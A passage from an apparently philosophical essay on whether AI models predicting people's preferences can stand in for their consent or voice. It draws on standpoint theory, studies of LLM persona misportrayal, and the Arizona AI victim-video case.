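The hospital could treat a prediction that Rosa would accept the rule as though she had accepted it. That wouldn't give it permission, even if the prediction were perfect, because Rosa can consent for herself and hasn't. The case for relying on predicted assent is stronger with an incapacitated patient, since nobody is bypassing a choice she could make, but even then the permission usually comes from someone else's authority. Predicted assent has only a limited role, in emergencies and trivial matters where asking is impossible or would defeat the purpose.

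The hospital could also use predicted assent as evidence of what people want or what is good for them, which is much easier to defend. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that a patient's preferences matter both under substituted judgement and when the aim is to do what is best for the patient. Evidence doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and a better source can correct it. If Rosa's proxy predicts yes and Rosa then says no, the hospital should drop the forecast. Before she has spoken, management can use forecasts to choose between drafts, so that the staff don't have to read six versions of a rule. Management should give the forecasts only as much weight as their measured accuracy on similar questions justifies.

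A more philosophical use comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which argues that an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the objections people would have to it with the objections others would have to the alternatives. Nobody has to consent, so Rosa's lack of consent is not a flaw in the test.

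But Scanlon's test depends on what people *could* reasonably reject, and a forecast only predicts what they *would* reject. Rosa might accept the rule because she is exhausted, even though she has a strong objection to it. A consultant might reject it because he can't stand the manager who wrote it. Counting predicted votes is therefore the wrong way to apply the test. If the rule puts night patients at serious risk and there is an easy alternative, that objection still stands even if 199 people who would find their screens a little tidier are predicted to say yes.

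Forecasts are more useful here for the reasons that come with them. Among 200 simulated explanations, there might be one about a doctor who covers four wards, which nobody in management had thought of. It would deserve attention even if the program had attributed it to the wrong nurse. Once the hospital has the reason, it can examine it directly and no longer needs the forecast. This redundancy is the objection that Enoch tried to answer, but it is not a problem here because Scanlon's test is about the reasons. The danger is that the model will produce only familiar reasons and the hospital will conclude that there are no others. Even if a rule passed the test, management would still be bound by its promise to hold a vote.

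The experiment by Levine and colleagues about forks on a neighbour's lawn illustrates the difference between these uses. A prediction that the neighbour would take a share of a million dollars is good evidence that the bargain suits him and that he couldn't reasonably reject it, but he hasn't accepted it if nobody has asked him.

### What five percent does

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the harm this does depends on how the hospital uses them. Suppose each of the 200 proxies has a 95 percent chance of being right, which is far better than anything researchers have shown for questions like this. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 people are misreported. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 proxies are right is

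0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about 0.004 percent. At 99 percent accuracy the chance is still only about 13 percent, and for an even chance each proxy would need to be right about 99.65 percent of the time. If the proxies share errors because they run on one model, they might be right about everyone more often, but on other occasions they would be wrong about dozens of people at once.

An accuracy of 95 percent is excellent for estimating the total. With 120 supporters and 80 opponents, and equal accuracy about both groups, the proxies would on average record 118 yes votes, 4 of them from opponents. The same result is much worse as a set of permissions, because four people who would refuse are recorded as having agreed. To find them, the hospital would have to ask all 118 people whose proxies said yes.

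At 70 percent accuracy, which is close to the best result in the Swiss study of resuscitation, the proxies misreport the views of 60 people. They record 108 yes votes, including 24 on behalf of people who oppose the rule.

A predictor with 95 percent accuracy can reduce errors about patients but add errors about staff. If relatives are right 68 percent of the time, they misjudge the wishes of about 64 of every 200 incapacitated patients. The predictor would misjudge about 10, or 54 fewer. It would also misjudge about 10 of the hospital's 200 staff, but they can speak for themselves, so a ballot would avoid nearly all of those errors.

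## Whether a model can speak from a marginalized standpoint

Those calculations assume that a proxy is equally likely to be wrong about anyone, but the ten people it misreports may not be a random sample. If outsiders wrote most of what a model has learned about a group, its errors about that group's members may all lean in the same direction, and others may already tend not to believe those members.

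Feminist philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1970s that marginalized people sometimes understand their own situation better than anyone else does. If this is right, a proxy can fail them in a way that can't be detected by counting how often its answers match theirs.

### What a standpoint is

Standpoint theory grew out of work by the political theorist Nancy Hartsock, the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologists Dorothy Smith and Patricia Hill Collins. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) identifies their shared starting point, which is that social location systematically shapes and limits what a person knows. Social location means a person's place in a hierarchy of power, including the work she does and the concepts she has for describing it. Hartsock took this idea from Marx and applied it to the paid and unpaid work that falls to women.

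The more controversial claim, which Wylie calls the inversion thesis, is that people dismissed as uneducated or unreliable may know some things better than the people above them. Collins's example is the Black women who worked as domestic servants for white families. Wylie adds a fictional one, the housekeeper Blanche in Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche's rich employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she finds evidence the police don't have while cleaning up their messes and taking out their garbage. When she is stuck, she turns to a friend who hears what other domestic workers know. She hides how much she has understood because it is safer if her employers think she is stupid.

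A *standpoint* is a critical understanding that people who share a social position gain by working out how power affects what they and others know. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) stresses that early standpoint theorists did not want anyone simply to accept what marginalized people believe, since a dominant ideology can distort their beliefs too.

Wylie says a workable version of standpoint theory can't assume that all members of a group, such as women, share an essence, or that oppressed people automatically know best. A worker in a factory on the Mexican border knows in detail how managers squeeze more work out of people, but may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia.

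The political theorist Susan Hekman objected that nobody had shown why research that starts from women's lives should be more objective. Wylie replies that objectivity is a set of ordinary virtues, such as fitting detailed evidence and agreeing with other things we know, and that some people are better placed to achieve them on some questions. This answer is persuasive partly because it claims little. It gives no general reason to believe a nurse over a model, so someone has to show in each case that the nurse is better placed on the question.

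The theory doesn't exclude outsiders either. Tilton (2024) writes in *That's Above My Paygrade* that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white women can achieve Black feminist ones, so we can't dismiss a model just because it isn't a nurse. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) adds that a standpoint stays connected to the group's social situation even when an outsider achieves it. The difficulty for a model is getting that connection.

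### What Rosa knows

Rosa is much better off than Blanche, with a licence, a union and a regular salary. But she works under doctors and managers who can overrule her, and she knows things about the triage assistant that aren't in any record of her.

Some of these are plain observations. The ranking changes only when somebody enters new vital signs, and at four in the morning that can be an hour late. Patients who speak little English tend to be ranked too low, because the evening staff write less about them.

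Other things took several people to work out. Doctors came when Rosa quoted a risk estimate, but asked if it could wait when she only said she was worried, so she used to think she was bad at explaining herself on the phone. Then she compared notes at handover and learned that the other women on nights had the same experience, while a male colleague could usually get a doctor to come by saying he was worried. So besides describing the patient, the estimate helps the women get taken seriously, and the rule would take that away. None of the nurses could have discovered this from her own shifts alone, which is roughly what standpoint theorists mean when they call a standpoint an achievement.

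There are also things she wouldn't tell her employer. She has noticed that the word "unsettled" in a patient's notes raises the estimate, and she makes sure to use it when a patient worries her. This may well have helped patients, but it could also get her disciplined. She would be most careful not to mention it in the surveys and appraisal interview that her proxy is based on. More surveys by the same employer would probably miss it too.

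### The objection step by step

The case against a model speaking from a standpoint like this one goes roughly as follows.

1. People in a subordinate position learn some things by living in it, and more by examining it together.
2. Outsiders wrote much of the text from which models learn about such people.
3. A model that has to speak as one of them therefore tends to give an outsider's picture.
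4. The model shares neither their risks nor their daily practice, so it can't correct the picture from experience.
5. It therefore can't bring up anything that nobody has written yet.

The claims about the training text and the resulting picture are empirical, and researchers have tested the second fairly directly. Whether a particular group knows something that others miss is also an empirical question, to be answered case by case. Hardly anyone disputes that models lack the group's risks and practice. Even *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), an essay that applies ideas from standpoint theory to language models, denies that Collins's use of lived experience as a criterion of meaning applies to them. People do dispute whether this lack matters when the model's answer is right, which is a philosophical question.

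The last step is too strong, because models can combine written facts into something nobody has written. Given the doctors' rota and the ward's phone log, a model might well suggest that night nurses use the estimates to get doctors to come. If it also had the assistant's usage log, it might find that nurses open the estimate a minute before they phone. But several other explanations would fit the same pattern, and Rosa knows which one is true. A more defensible version is that a model can't know something about a group's life until somebody records evidence of it, and that people with little power often have fewer chances to record it and more reasons not to.

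Some knowledge also circulates only inside a group. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis 2018) distinguishes the concepts that members of a community share with one another from those they share with outsiders. Night nurses might have a word for a patient whose numbers are fine but who is about to get worse. If they use it only on the ward, the word won't be in a model's training text.

### Insiders, outsiders and models

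*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the most direct test of whether models portray a group as an outsider would. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of the real members or the imitators.

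One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society. The researchers compared four models on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' answers than to those of people with the identity in 18 comparisons for impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this was true in 27 of 48 comparisons for impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

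White people had the highest figure on the first question, at 23 out of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so most text that mentions it comes from others, while other people often discuss blind and non-binary people. The error therefore seems to depend on who writes about whom, and not directly on who has power. Power does affect how much harm the error causes, because a White person whom a model misportrays has plenty of other ways to be heard.

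Wang and colleagues also found that the models *flatten* groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and likely answers resemble one another. When GPT models answered a question 100 times, the answers typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. When asked about being non-binary, the models kept mentioning people who ignore one's pronouns, while real participants described using more than one set of pronouns, or disagreements about who counts as non-binary. With the randomness turned up, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

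The models Wang and colleagues tested date from the summer of 2023, but they expected their findings to outlast those models, because newer ones still learn mostly by predicting online text. Also in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 American groups. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) reports that the models reflected the views of people over 65, widowed people and regular churchgoers especially poorly.

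### Tests with newer models

Tests from 2026 partly support that expectation, although they do not repeat the comparison with imitators. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, so none is from the newest generation. To see how strongly group membership predicted the answers, the researchers calculated

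η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

The measure is 0 if a person's group reveals nothing about their answer, and 1 if it determines the answer. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, and 60 to 69 percent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent among real Americans and up to 67 percent among simulated ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

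Chen and colleagues call this the opposite of flattening, but they use the word to mean a loss of differences between groups, whereas Wang and colleagues mean a loss of variety inside each group. A model can therefore flatten in Wang's sense while doing the opposite in Chen's. Take two equally large groups whose average answers on a five-point scale are 2.8 and 3.2, with a variance of 1 inside each group. The variance between the groups is 0.04, so η² is 0.04/1.04, or about 4 percent. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the variance inside each group to 0.04, η² rises to 50 percent. The models in the study also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. A team looking for the group that felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases.

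*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found something similar when simulated Republicans and Democrats read a briefing and then rated statements about the parties. The GPT-5.1 personas reversed the human pattern on statements about the opposing party. The Gemini personas came close to the human pattern on those statements but reversed it on statements about their own party. The researchers conclude that each model fell back on a different partisan stereotype instead of reasoning from the briefing. Partisans aren't a marginalized group, but the same reliance on stereotypes would do more harm to groups that face worse ones.

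A distorted portrait may also be flattering. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how models depict disabled people, warns that portraits made up only of strength and grace can hide hardship. If a proxy for a porter with a bad back portrays him as endlessly resilient, it may accept a rule that adds to his lifting. When models invent people, some groups hardly appear. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues had five models create people from answers to personality questionnaires, and the results were disproportionately young, educated, white, heterosexual and Western. But when the researchers set the answers to give the highest psychoticism score, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people.

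None of these studies tested nurses, and most gave the model only a few facts about a person. Chen and colleagues make no claim about richer personas, so the results are relevant to Rosa's twin mainly on matters her record doesn't cover.

### When a model estimates better than a member

There is also good evidence on the other side. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already rated the 120 comments for themselves, and their ratings supplied the correct answers. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

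A biased model can estimate the percentage of women who find a comment toxic more accurately than one woman's rating does. Suppose the true figure is 60 percent. One woman's rating is yes or no, so its average squared error as an estimate of the percentage is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always answers 80 percent is wrong by 20 points every time, but its squared error is only 0.2² = 0.04. The average of six women's ratings does as well, since 0.24/6 = 0.04, and the average of seven does better. With fewer than six women, the model does better because its answer is steady, while ratings vary from woman to woman. A woman whose rating differs from the majority's hasn't made a mistake, since she was reporting her own view.

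On a second set of data, Amin and colleagues found that the models' errors grew as the group became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups, such as Black people compared with White people. People were also significantly better than most of the models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. The researchers say that where the models do have an advantage, it doesn't come from lived experience, and that direct participation may matter more than accuracy when the stakes are high.

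A model might therefore estimate how many nurses are tired of alerts better than any one nurse could. But night nurses who need a number before a doctor will believe them are a small, specific group, and the models did worst on such groups. The method also works only once somebody has thought of the question, and nobody in management would have asked what share of nurses use the estimates to get doctors to believe them.

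### Replacing research participants

Researchers have an obvious motive for using simulated participants, since models are cheap and don't miss appointments.

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) interviewed qualitative researchers, whose work depends on long conversations with participants, about replacing those participants with models. The study concludes that this erases community perspectives and takes away participants' chance to consent or refuse. It also amplifies the researcher's own position, because the researcher writes the prompt and no participant can object that the question misses the point. Management is in the same situation when it writes the prompt for Rosa's proxy.

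Better matching would still leave a difficulty. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) point out in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that reproducing an output doesn't show that it was produced in the same way. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply, though most people don't multiply that way. This difference in process matters most when nobody has yet compared a model's answers with people's, as with a question about a redrafted rule.

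Wang and colleagues accept simulated participants more readily in pilot studies, or where the material would distress real people. They are most worried about using them for questions that only members of a group can answer.

### Speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged and, if so, by what criteria. By then, some feminists rejected the practice altogether, even when women spoke for other women.

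Refusing to speak also has drawbacks. "The Problem of Speaking for Others" describes a white theorist whose audience expected him to discuss feminist and postcolonial criticism. He said that as a white man he wasn't qualified to speak for those perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. This disappointed the audience, which included many white women and people from oppressed minorities.

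Alcoff recommends examining who is speaking, why they want to speak, whom they answer to, and what effect their words will have where they are heard. A model has no motive to examine, so the question of motive applies to management, which wants to get a rule adopted without a meeting.

Sometimes the right thing to do is to make room for others to speak. The writer Lee Maracle asked Anne Cameron, who had retold Northwest Coast Native American stories, to stop telling the stories of Indigenous women. Dark Matter's *Nobody Home* (1990) quotes Maracle's reason: "If Anne takes up that space there is no room for us at all." Cameron agreed. This objection would apply even if Cameron's books were accurate.

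### Three replies

Defenders of proxies can argue again that a flawed voice is better than none. The hospital's night cleaners work for an outside contractor, so they aren't among the 200 staff, although they are sometimes the first to find a patient on the floor. A model that lists everyone the rule affects might name them when management had forgotten them. That would be a gain, and the model wouldn't have to pretend to be a cleaner.

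This reply works only if the cleaners would otherwise go unheard, but the proxy can help to cause that. The committee may read a fluent page of the cleaners' supposed concerns, feel that it has heard from them, and so not ask them. *From Bias to Positionality* is concerned with this *credibility excess*, which means giving a source more belief than is warranted. Even on this reply, the voice isn't the cleaners' own, so the reply better supports using a model to find out whom to ask than using one to answer for them.

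Another reply is that human spokespeople distort too. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticizes the habit of deferring to whichever member of an oppressed group is in the room. He thinks the problem arises because the people who get into the room are seldom typical of those who don't, not because anyone acts in bad faith. Townsend and Lupin describe audiences that keep treating someone as a group's voice even though both the person and the group deny it. If management invites the one nurse on its planning committee, she may know no more than Rosa's twin about how night staff get doctors to come.

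This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that sharing an identity is enough, though standpoint theorists don't think that. But Táíwò's complaint is about who gets into the room, and using a model as a proxy lets nobody in. The model draws on information that has already reached management. The nurse on the committee can also go up to the ward at handover, hear that she is wrong, and come back with a different account.

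The most consequential reply is that a community could build its own model. Wang and colleagues do not make claims about models trained on text explicitly linked to its authors' identities, but one of their experiments suggests that the link matters. When they gave the models a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers often came closer to what Black participants had written, though a gap remained. Names appear beside what people write themselves, while labels often appear in what others write about them.

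Night nurses could write down what they know, train or instruct a model with it, question it at handover and correct it when it sounds wrong. Proposing this means accepting that a persona prompt to a general model isn't enough. The model's role would also change, because the standpoint would still be the nurses' own and the model would convey it in meetings, like a pamphlet that can answer questions. The nurses would have to keep the model up to date, since it wouldn't detect on its own when a new version of the triage assistant behaved differently.

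The nurses would also have to decide who counts as the community, since agency staff and permanent staff may not want the same things. Once management can question the model, whatever the nurses put into it is no longer private. They might include the fact that doctors respond to a number but leave out the trick with the word "unsettled". The model could then only guess about the trick, and managers could learn about it only from a nurse who trusted them enough to explain.

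## Whether being spoken for by a model is itself a wrong

Suppose instead that the hospital buys a proxy that has never been wrong about Rosa. It rejects the triage rule for exactly her reasons and leaves out the trick with the word "unsettled", as she would have. Rosa may still be angry when she wakes up and hears about this, but it is harder to say why, because the committee received the same message she would have given it.

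She could complain that nobody heard her out or answered her, that putting a simulation in her place treats her presence as unimportant, or that the hospital used her as a kind of character without asking. People may well have all three complaints at once, but answering one may not answer the others.

### Being heard and answered

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall describes someone standing on your foot. A bystander could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. If you tell the person to get off, you give him a different kind of reason. You are making a demand you have the standing to make, and he has to answer to you if he ignores it. Darwall calls such reasons *second-personal*, and he thinks a person's dignity includes the standing to make demands like this.

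The committee can learn from a perfect proxy, as it could from a bystander, how the rule would hurt Rosa, but she has demanded nothing. If she objects in person, the committee has to answer her or visibly refuse to. She can then accept the answer and drop her objection, or tell them it isn't good enough. The hospital could simulate this exchange too, and correctly predict that a certain answer would satisfy her, but nobody would have given her that answer.

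Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, makes a related argument about courts in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). Deciding how a law applies to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a view of the matter. A hearing lets her present that view, and the court has to respond to it with reasons. On this account, if a court skipped the hearing because it could predict everything she would say, it would be treating her too much like the house.

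Waldron writes about institutions that can send people to prison, so his argument applies less strongly to a staff consultation. Neither he nor Darwall shows that Rosa has a claim to a hearing on everything that affects her. But the triage rule affects how she looks after patients at night, and management has promised the staff a say.

### What the substitution expresses

Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that actions express attitudes, and that an action can wrong someone by expressing the wrong attitude towards them. What an action expresses depends on more than the agent's intentions. A host who seats one guest in the kitchen because the table is full may intend no insult, but the guest has a fair complaint if the host never thought of squeezing in another chair.

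On this view, using proxies can wrong the staff even if management means well. Running 200 proxies when an email would reach nearly all of the 200 people suggests that management wants the staff's answers but finds the staff a nuisance. Better proxies don't remove this complaint and may make it worse, because the more exactly a proxy matches Rosa, the easier it is to treat her as dispensable.

In a sceptical article published alongside theirs, the legal scholar Matthew Adler denied that such meanings matter morally in themselves. Perhaps the insult to Rosa is only a sign of some other wrong, such as denying her a hearing she was entitled to. Simulations used before a consultation give his view some support. If management used the proxies only to choose a draft for a staff meeting, hardly anyone would feel insulted, and nobody would have lost a hearing.

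*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation in city planning, notes that venture-funded firms now sell "synthetic audiences", simulated respondents that predict how a public might react to a proposal. It accepts that these can suggest questions people might ask, for example about cost, but it relied on human participants for criticism and ideas. Jang and colleagues go further and argue in their ethics statement against letting simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. They base this argument on their results, so it would lose much of its force if the simulations were accurate, but the expressive complaint would remain.

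### Control of one's voice and likeness

People who agree to one use of their face, voice or words can still object to another. Molly Tranchin, an American influencer, sued the underwear company EBY in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Testing The Influencer Sponsorship Relationship*, she alleges that she agreed to appear in modest promotional footage, which the company then used AI to turn into an explicit version and published without her consent.

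People can object even to an accurate description of themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, one participant objected to a draft description that placed them "in mid-life", though this may well have been true. The researcher then checked the descriptions for similar phrases and edited them.

Rosa's proxy has no face or voice, so her complaint is milder than Tranchin's. It would be stronger if the hospital animated her staff photograph and had it tell the committee, in her voice, how much she relies on the risk estimates. Even if she would have chosen every word, the committee would see her giving a statement she never gave.

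### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, during a confrontation between drivers at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's relatives and friends gave victim impact statements, which tell a court how a crime has affected people. The last statement was a nearly four-minute video in which Pelkey appeared to speak.

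Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. As Kim reports in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), Wales had spent two years collecting things to say at the sentencing, but got stuck because she had not forgiven Horcasitas and was sure her brother would have. She found it easy to write as him. Her husband and a business partner then used several AI tools to animate Pelkey's funeral photograph and reproduce his voice from a short video. They also trimmed his beard and recreated his laugh.

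In the script, Pelkey says that he believes in forgiveness and that he and Horcasitas might have been friends in another life. He never says that he forgives him. Wales thought he would have, but *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that she called forgiveness a personal choice and said she "wasn't going to make him do that". Her caution makes sense, because forgiveness, like consent, has to come from the right person. But although the script never stated it, the judge, Todd Lang, said afterwards that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas reflected the character he had heard about that day.

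Lang had some warning that the words were not Pelkey's. Wales told the court that she kept thinking about what her brother would have said, and the video opened by explaining that it was an AI recreation. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, replied that the video itself didn't disclose who wrote it. Lang seems to have understood at one point that the words reflected the family's view of Pelkey, since he told them that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". But in other remarks he called the video genuine and spoke of the forgiveness as Pelkey's own.

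Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Balls & Strikes, a website that comments on the courts, argued that a display of magnanimity had helped the family get the maximum sentence they wanted. That is possible, but the sentences as a whole support the argument less than the manslaughter sentence alone. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangering others, and Lang let him serve both terms at once. The prosecution had wanted him to serve them consecutively, so his total sentence was shorter than it had requested.

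The defence had no advance notice of the video and didn't object to it. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, told Martinson that he had no basis for an objection because victims have a lot of freedom in what they present. Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and it was consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read in court. The three judges answered that the video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them, and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim himself thinks. They wrote that no disclaimer could cure this. They did not object to the video's real footage of Pelkey.

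By late October, prosecutors were appealing to the state Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). Wales said the family's job had been to humanize her brother and that the video was meant to be emotional. She has also said she is ready to read the same words herself at a new hearing.

### Voicing a script and forecasting a view

That second reading would separate predicting a person's views from imitating the person, which are easy to confuse. In Pelkey's case, as far as the published accounts show, Wales, not a model, predicted what he thought, and the software gave her prediction his face and voice. Rosa's proxy predicts her view but doesn't imitate her.

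| Case | Who works out the view | Who appears to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Pelkey video | Wales | Pelkey |
| Wales reads the script at a new hearing | Wales | Wales |
| Rosa's proxy | A model | Nobody, but the vote is in Rosa's name |
| Avatar with a script generated from a dead person's messages | A model | The dead person |

Melanie Foote, a Kentucky public defence official, told Martinson that she worries about the arrangement in the last row, because judges who have heard of the Pelkey video might admit a video of this kind without noticing the difference.

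The appeal judges objected mainly to presenting the script in Pelkey's voice. If Wales reads it as her own account of what her brother would have said, the judge can give it whatever weight a sister's opinion deserves. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, also objects to predicting what he would have said. She told Martinson that a violent crime can change people's lifelong views, and nobody can know how this one would have changed Pelkey's. Wales's brother John, who told her that the video was what Pelkey would have said, may be right, but everything the family knew about Pelkey came from before he was shot.

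The ruling protects Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing, so it doesn't establish that anyone wronged Pelkey. If anyone did, it was probably by using his likeness. Foote pointed out that Pelkey had no chance to consent. But families use photographs of the dead all the time, and Jessica Gattuso, the family's lawyer, thought the video wasn't much different from the slideshow shown in court. Unlike a photograph, though, the video shows Pelkey addressing his killer. Wales seems to have felt that permission would help. After making the video, she recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs her voice.

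Horcasitas has the more natural complaint about not being heard. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that his lawyer argued he had no meaningful opportunity to rebut the video. Wales also has a claim to be heard. KJZZ's *Arizona ruling says judges can’t bar journalists from sharing what is said* (2026), a report on a different murder case, explains that Arizona law treats survivors as victims and entitles them to "fairness, respect and dignity". She can exercise her right to be heard by speaking as herself.

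The expressive complaint is weakest in Pelkey's case. Balls & Strikes wrote that such videos reduce grief to spectacle, and some people in the courtroom may have felt that way. But the family made the video because Pelkey could not be there, and nobody used it to avoid having him there.

### How people react to being represented

Living people can say whether they mind a model speaking for them. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants joined a discussion themselves and also had an agent speak for them. As a baseline, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

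Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents well above the single model. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. Participants also rated both the agents and direct discussion highly on questions about ethical treatment, which came from research on when people find a decision process fair (procedural justice).

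This result favors proxies, but it doesn't show how people would compare being represented by an agent with meeting other people, because the other speakers in the direct discussions were AI agents. The participants had also volunteered for a study and talked to the agent that would represent them, so we can learn little from their ratings about people in Rosa's position.

Older research supports the idea that people care about being heard even when it gives them no influence. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students goals for a task. Some students could give an opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer change the goal, still judged it fairer than those who never spoke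 did.

The result should also worry anyone who relies on fairness ratings, because it means an institution can make people feel fairly treated by listening to them and then ignoring what they say. Proxies could have the same effect. The people who endorsed their home energy agents' views too readily had helped design those agents, and the researcher calls such participation an "overtrust engine".

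People also want to see what happened to their contribution. Participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) who voted on proposals liked knowing that their votes counted as much as anyone else's and seeing how others had voted. One person wanted a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. Another's sense of having a voice depended on whether they got the result they wanted.

There is little evidence on whether asking people first makes them more willing to accept a proxy. When the energy researcher asked his 12 participants how they wanted an AI agent to represent them, all initially preferred one that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission. Some doubted whether they could trust an agent from a self-interested party such as an energy supplier, and a hospital that wants its rule adopted is in a similar position. None of these studies tested the question directly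 by giving everyone an equally accurate proxy and varying only whether they were asked first.

### Three replies

Defenders of proxies can point out that we let other people speak for us every day. Lavi compares an AI surrogate to hiring a lawyer, and clients don't feel that having a lawyer makes them unimportant. This largely answers the expressive complaint, because sending a representative doesn't usually belittle the person represented. It answers the complaint about being heard only if the representative brings replies back to that person. A good lawyer takes an offer to her client, who can refuse it, but Rosa's proxy takes nothing back to her.

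The comparison with lawyers doesn't answer the complaint about likeness, because lawyers speak as themselves. Most people would be uncomfortable with a lawyer who wore a mask of her client's face in court and spoke in his voice. Judges in New York reacted quickly in 2025 when a man without a lawyer had an avatar argue his appeal. According to KVIA, he hadn't first made clear that the avatar wasn't a real person. He had chosen the avatar himself, so he had no complaint, but the judges were entitled to know who was addressing them.

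Another reply is that some people can't speak at all. "We have to give him a voice," Wales said of her brother. This reply answers the expressive complaint well, since a simulation can't push aside someone who could never have come. It also removes the dead or unconscious person's own complaint about not being heard, because they couldn't have been heard anyway. But other people in the room may still need to question whoever is really speaking, as Horcasitas did. The likeness complaint may even be stronger, because the person can't object to the portrayal. Sellitti's suggestion to have the avatar read something Pelkey had written about forgiveness while he was alive would reduce that complaint. The reply doesn't apply to Rosa, who can speak for herself by the evening.

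The most promising reply is that using an open proxy that people can correct may show more concern for them than not consulting them at all. Suppose management would otherwise adopt the triage rule without consulting anyone. If it instead sends each nurse a draft of her predicted objection, clearly marked as a guess, and a manager answers those who write back, the staff get more attention than they would have had. That meets the expressive complaint, and it largely meets the complaint about being heard, because a nurse who replies is now speaking for herself. It meets the likeness complaint only if she can have her proxy deleted as well as corrected.

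Openness requires disclosing more than the use of AI. The Pelkey video disclosed from the start that AI had produced it, but viewers also needed to know that a sister was speaking for her brother. Telling the hospital committee only that "this response was generated by AI" would likewise be inadequate, because the committee wouldn't learn that Rosa has never seen the response.

Correcting a proxy also takes time from people who never asked for one. If Rosa's bank, landlord and city council each set one up, she could spend her free evenings correcting all three. Asking her first would take the bank, landlord and council one message each, and if she said no, she would have nothing to correct.

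## Proxies that people appoint, instruct and can dismiss

If Rosa says yes to one of those messages, the bank, landlord or council has her permission to speak for her. But that organization still chose the proxy, wrote its instructions and decides when to switch it off. She would have more control over an *appointed proxy*, which she chooses, instructs and can dismiss herself. People who compare an AI proxy to a lawyer usually have this kind in mind.

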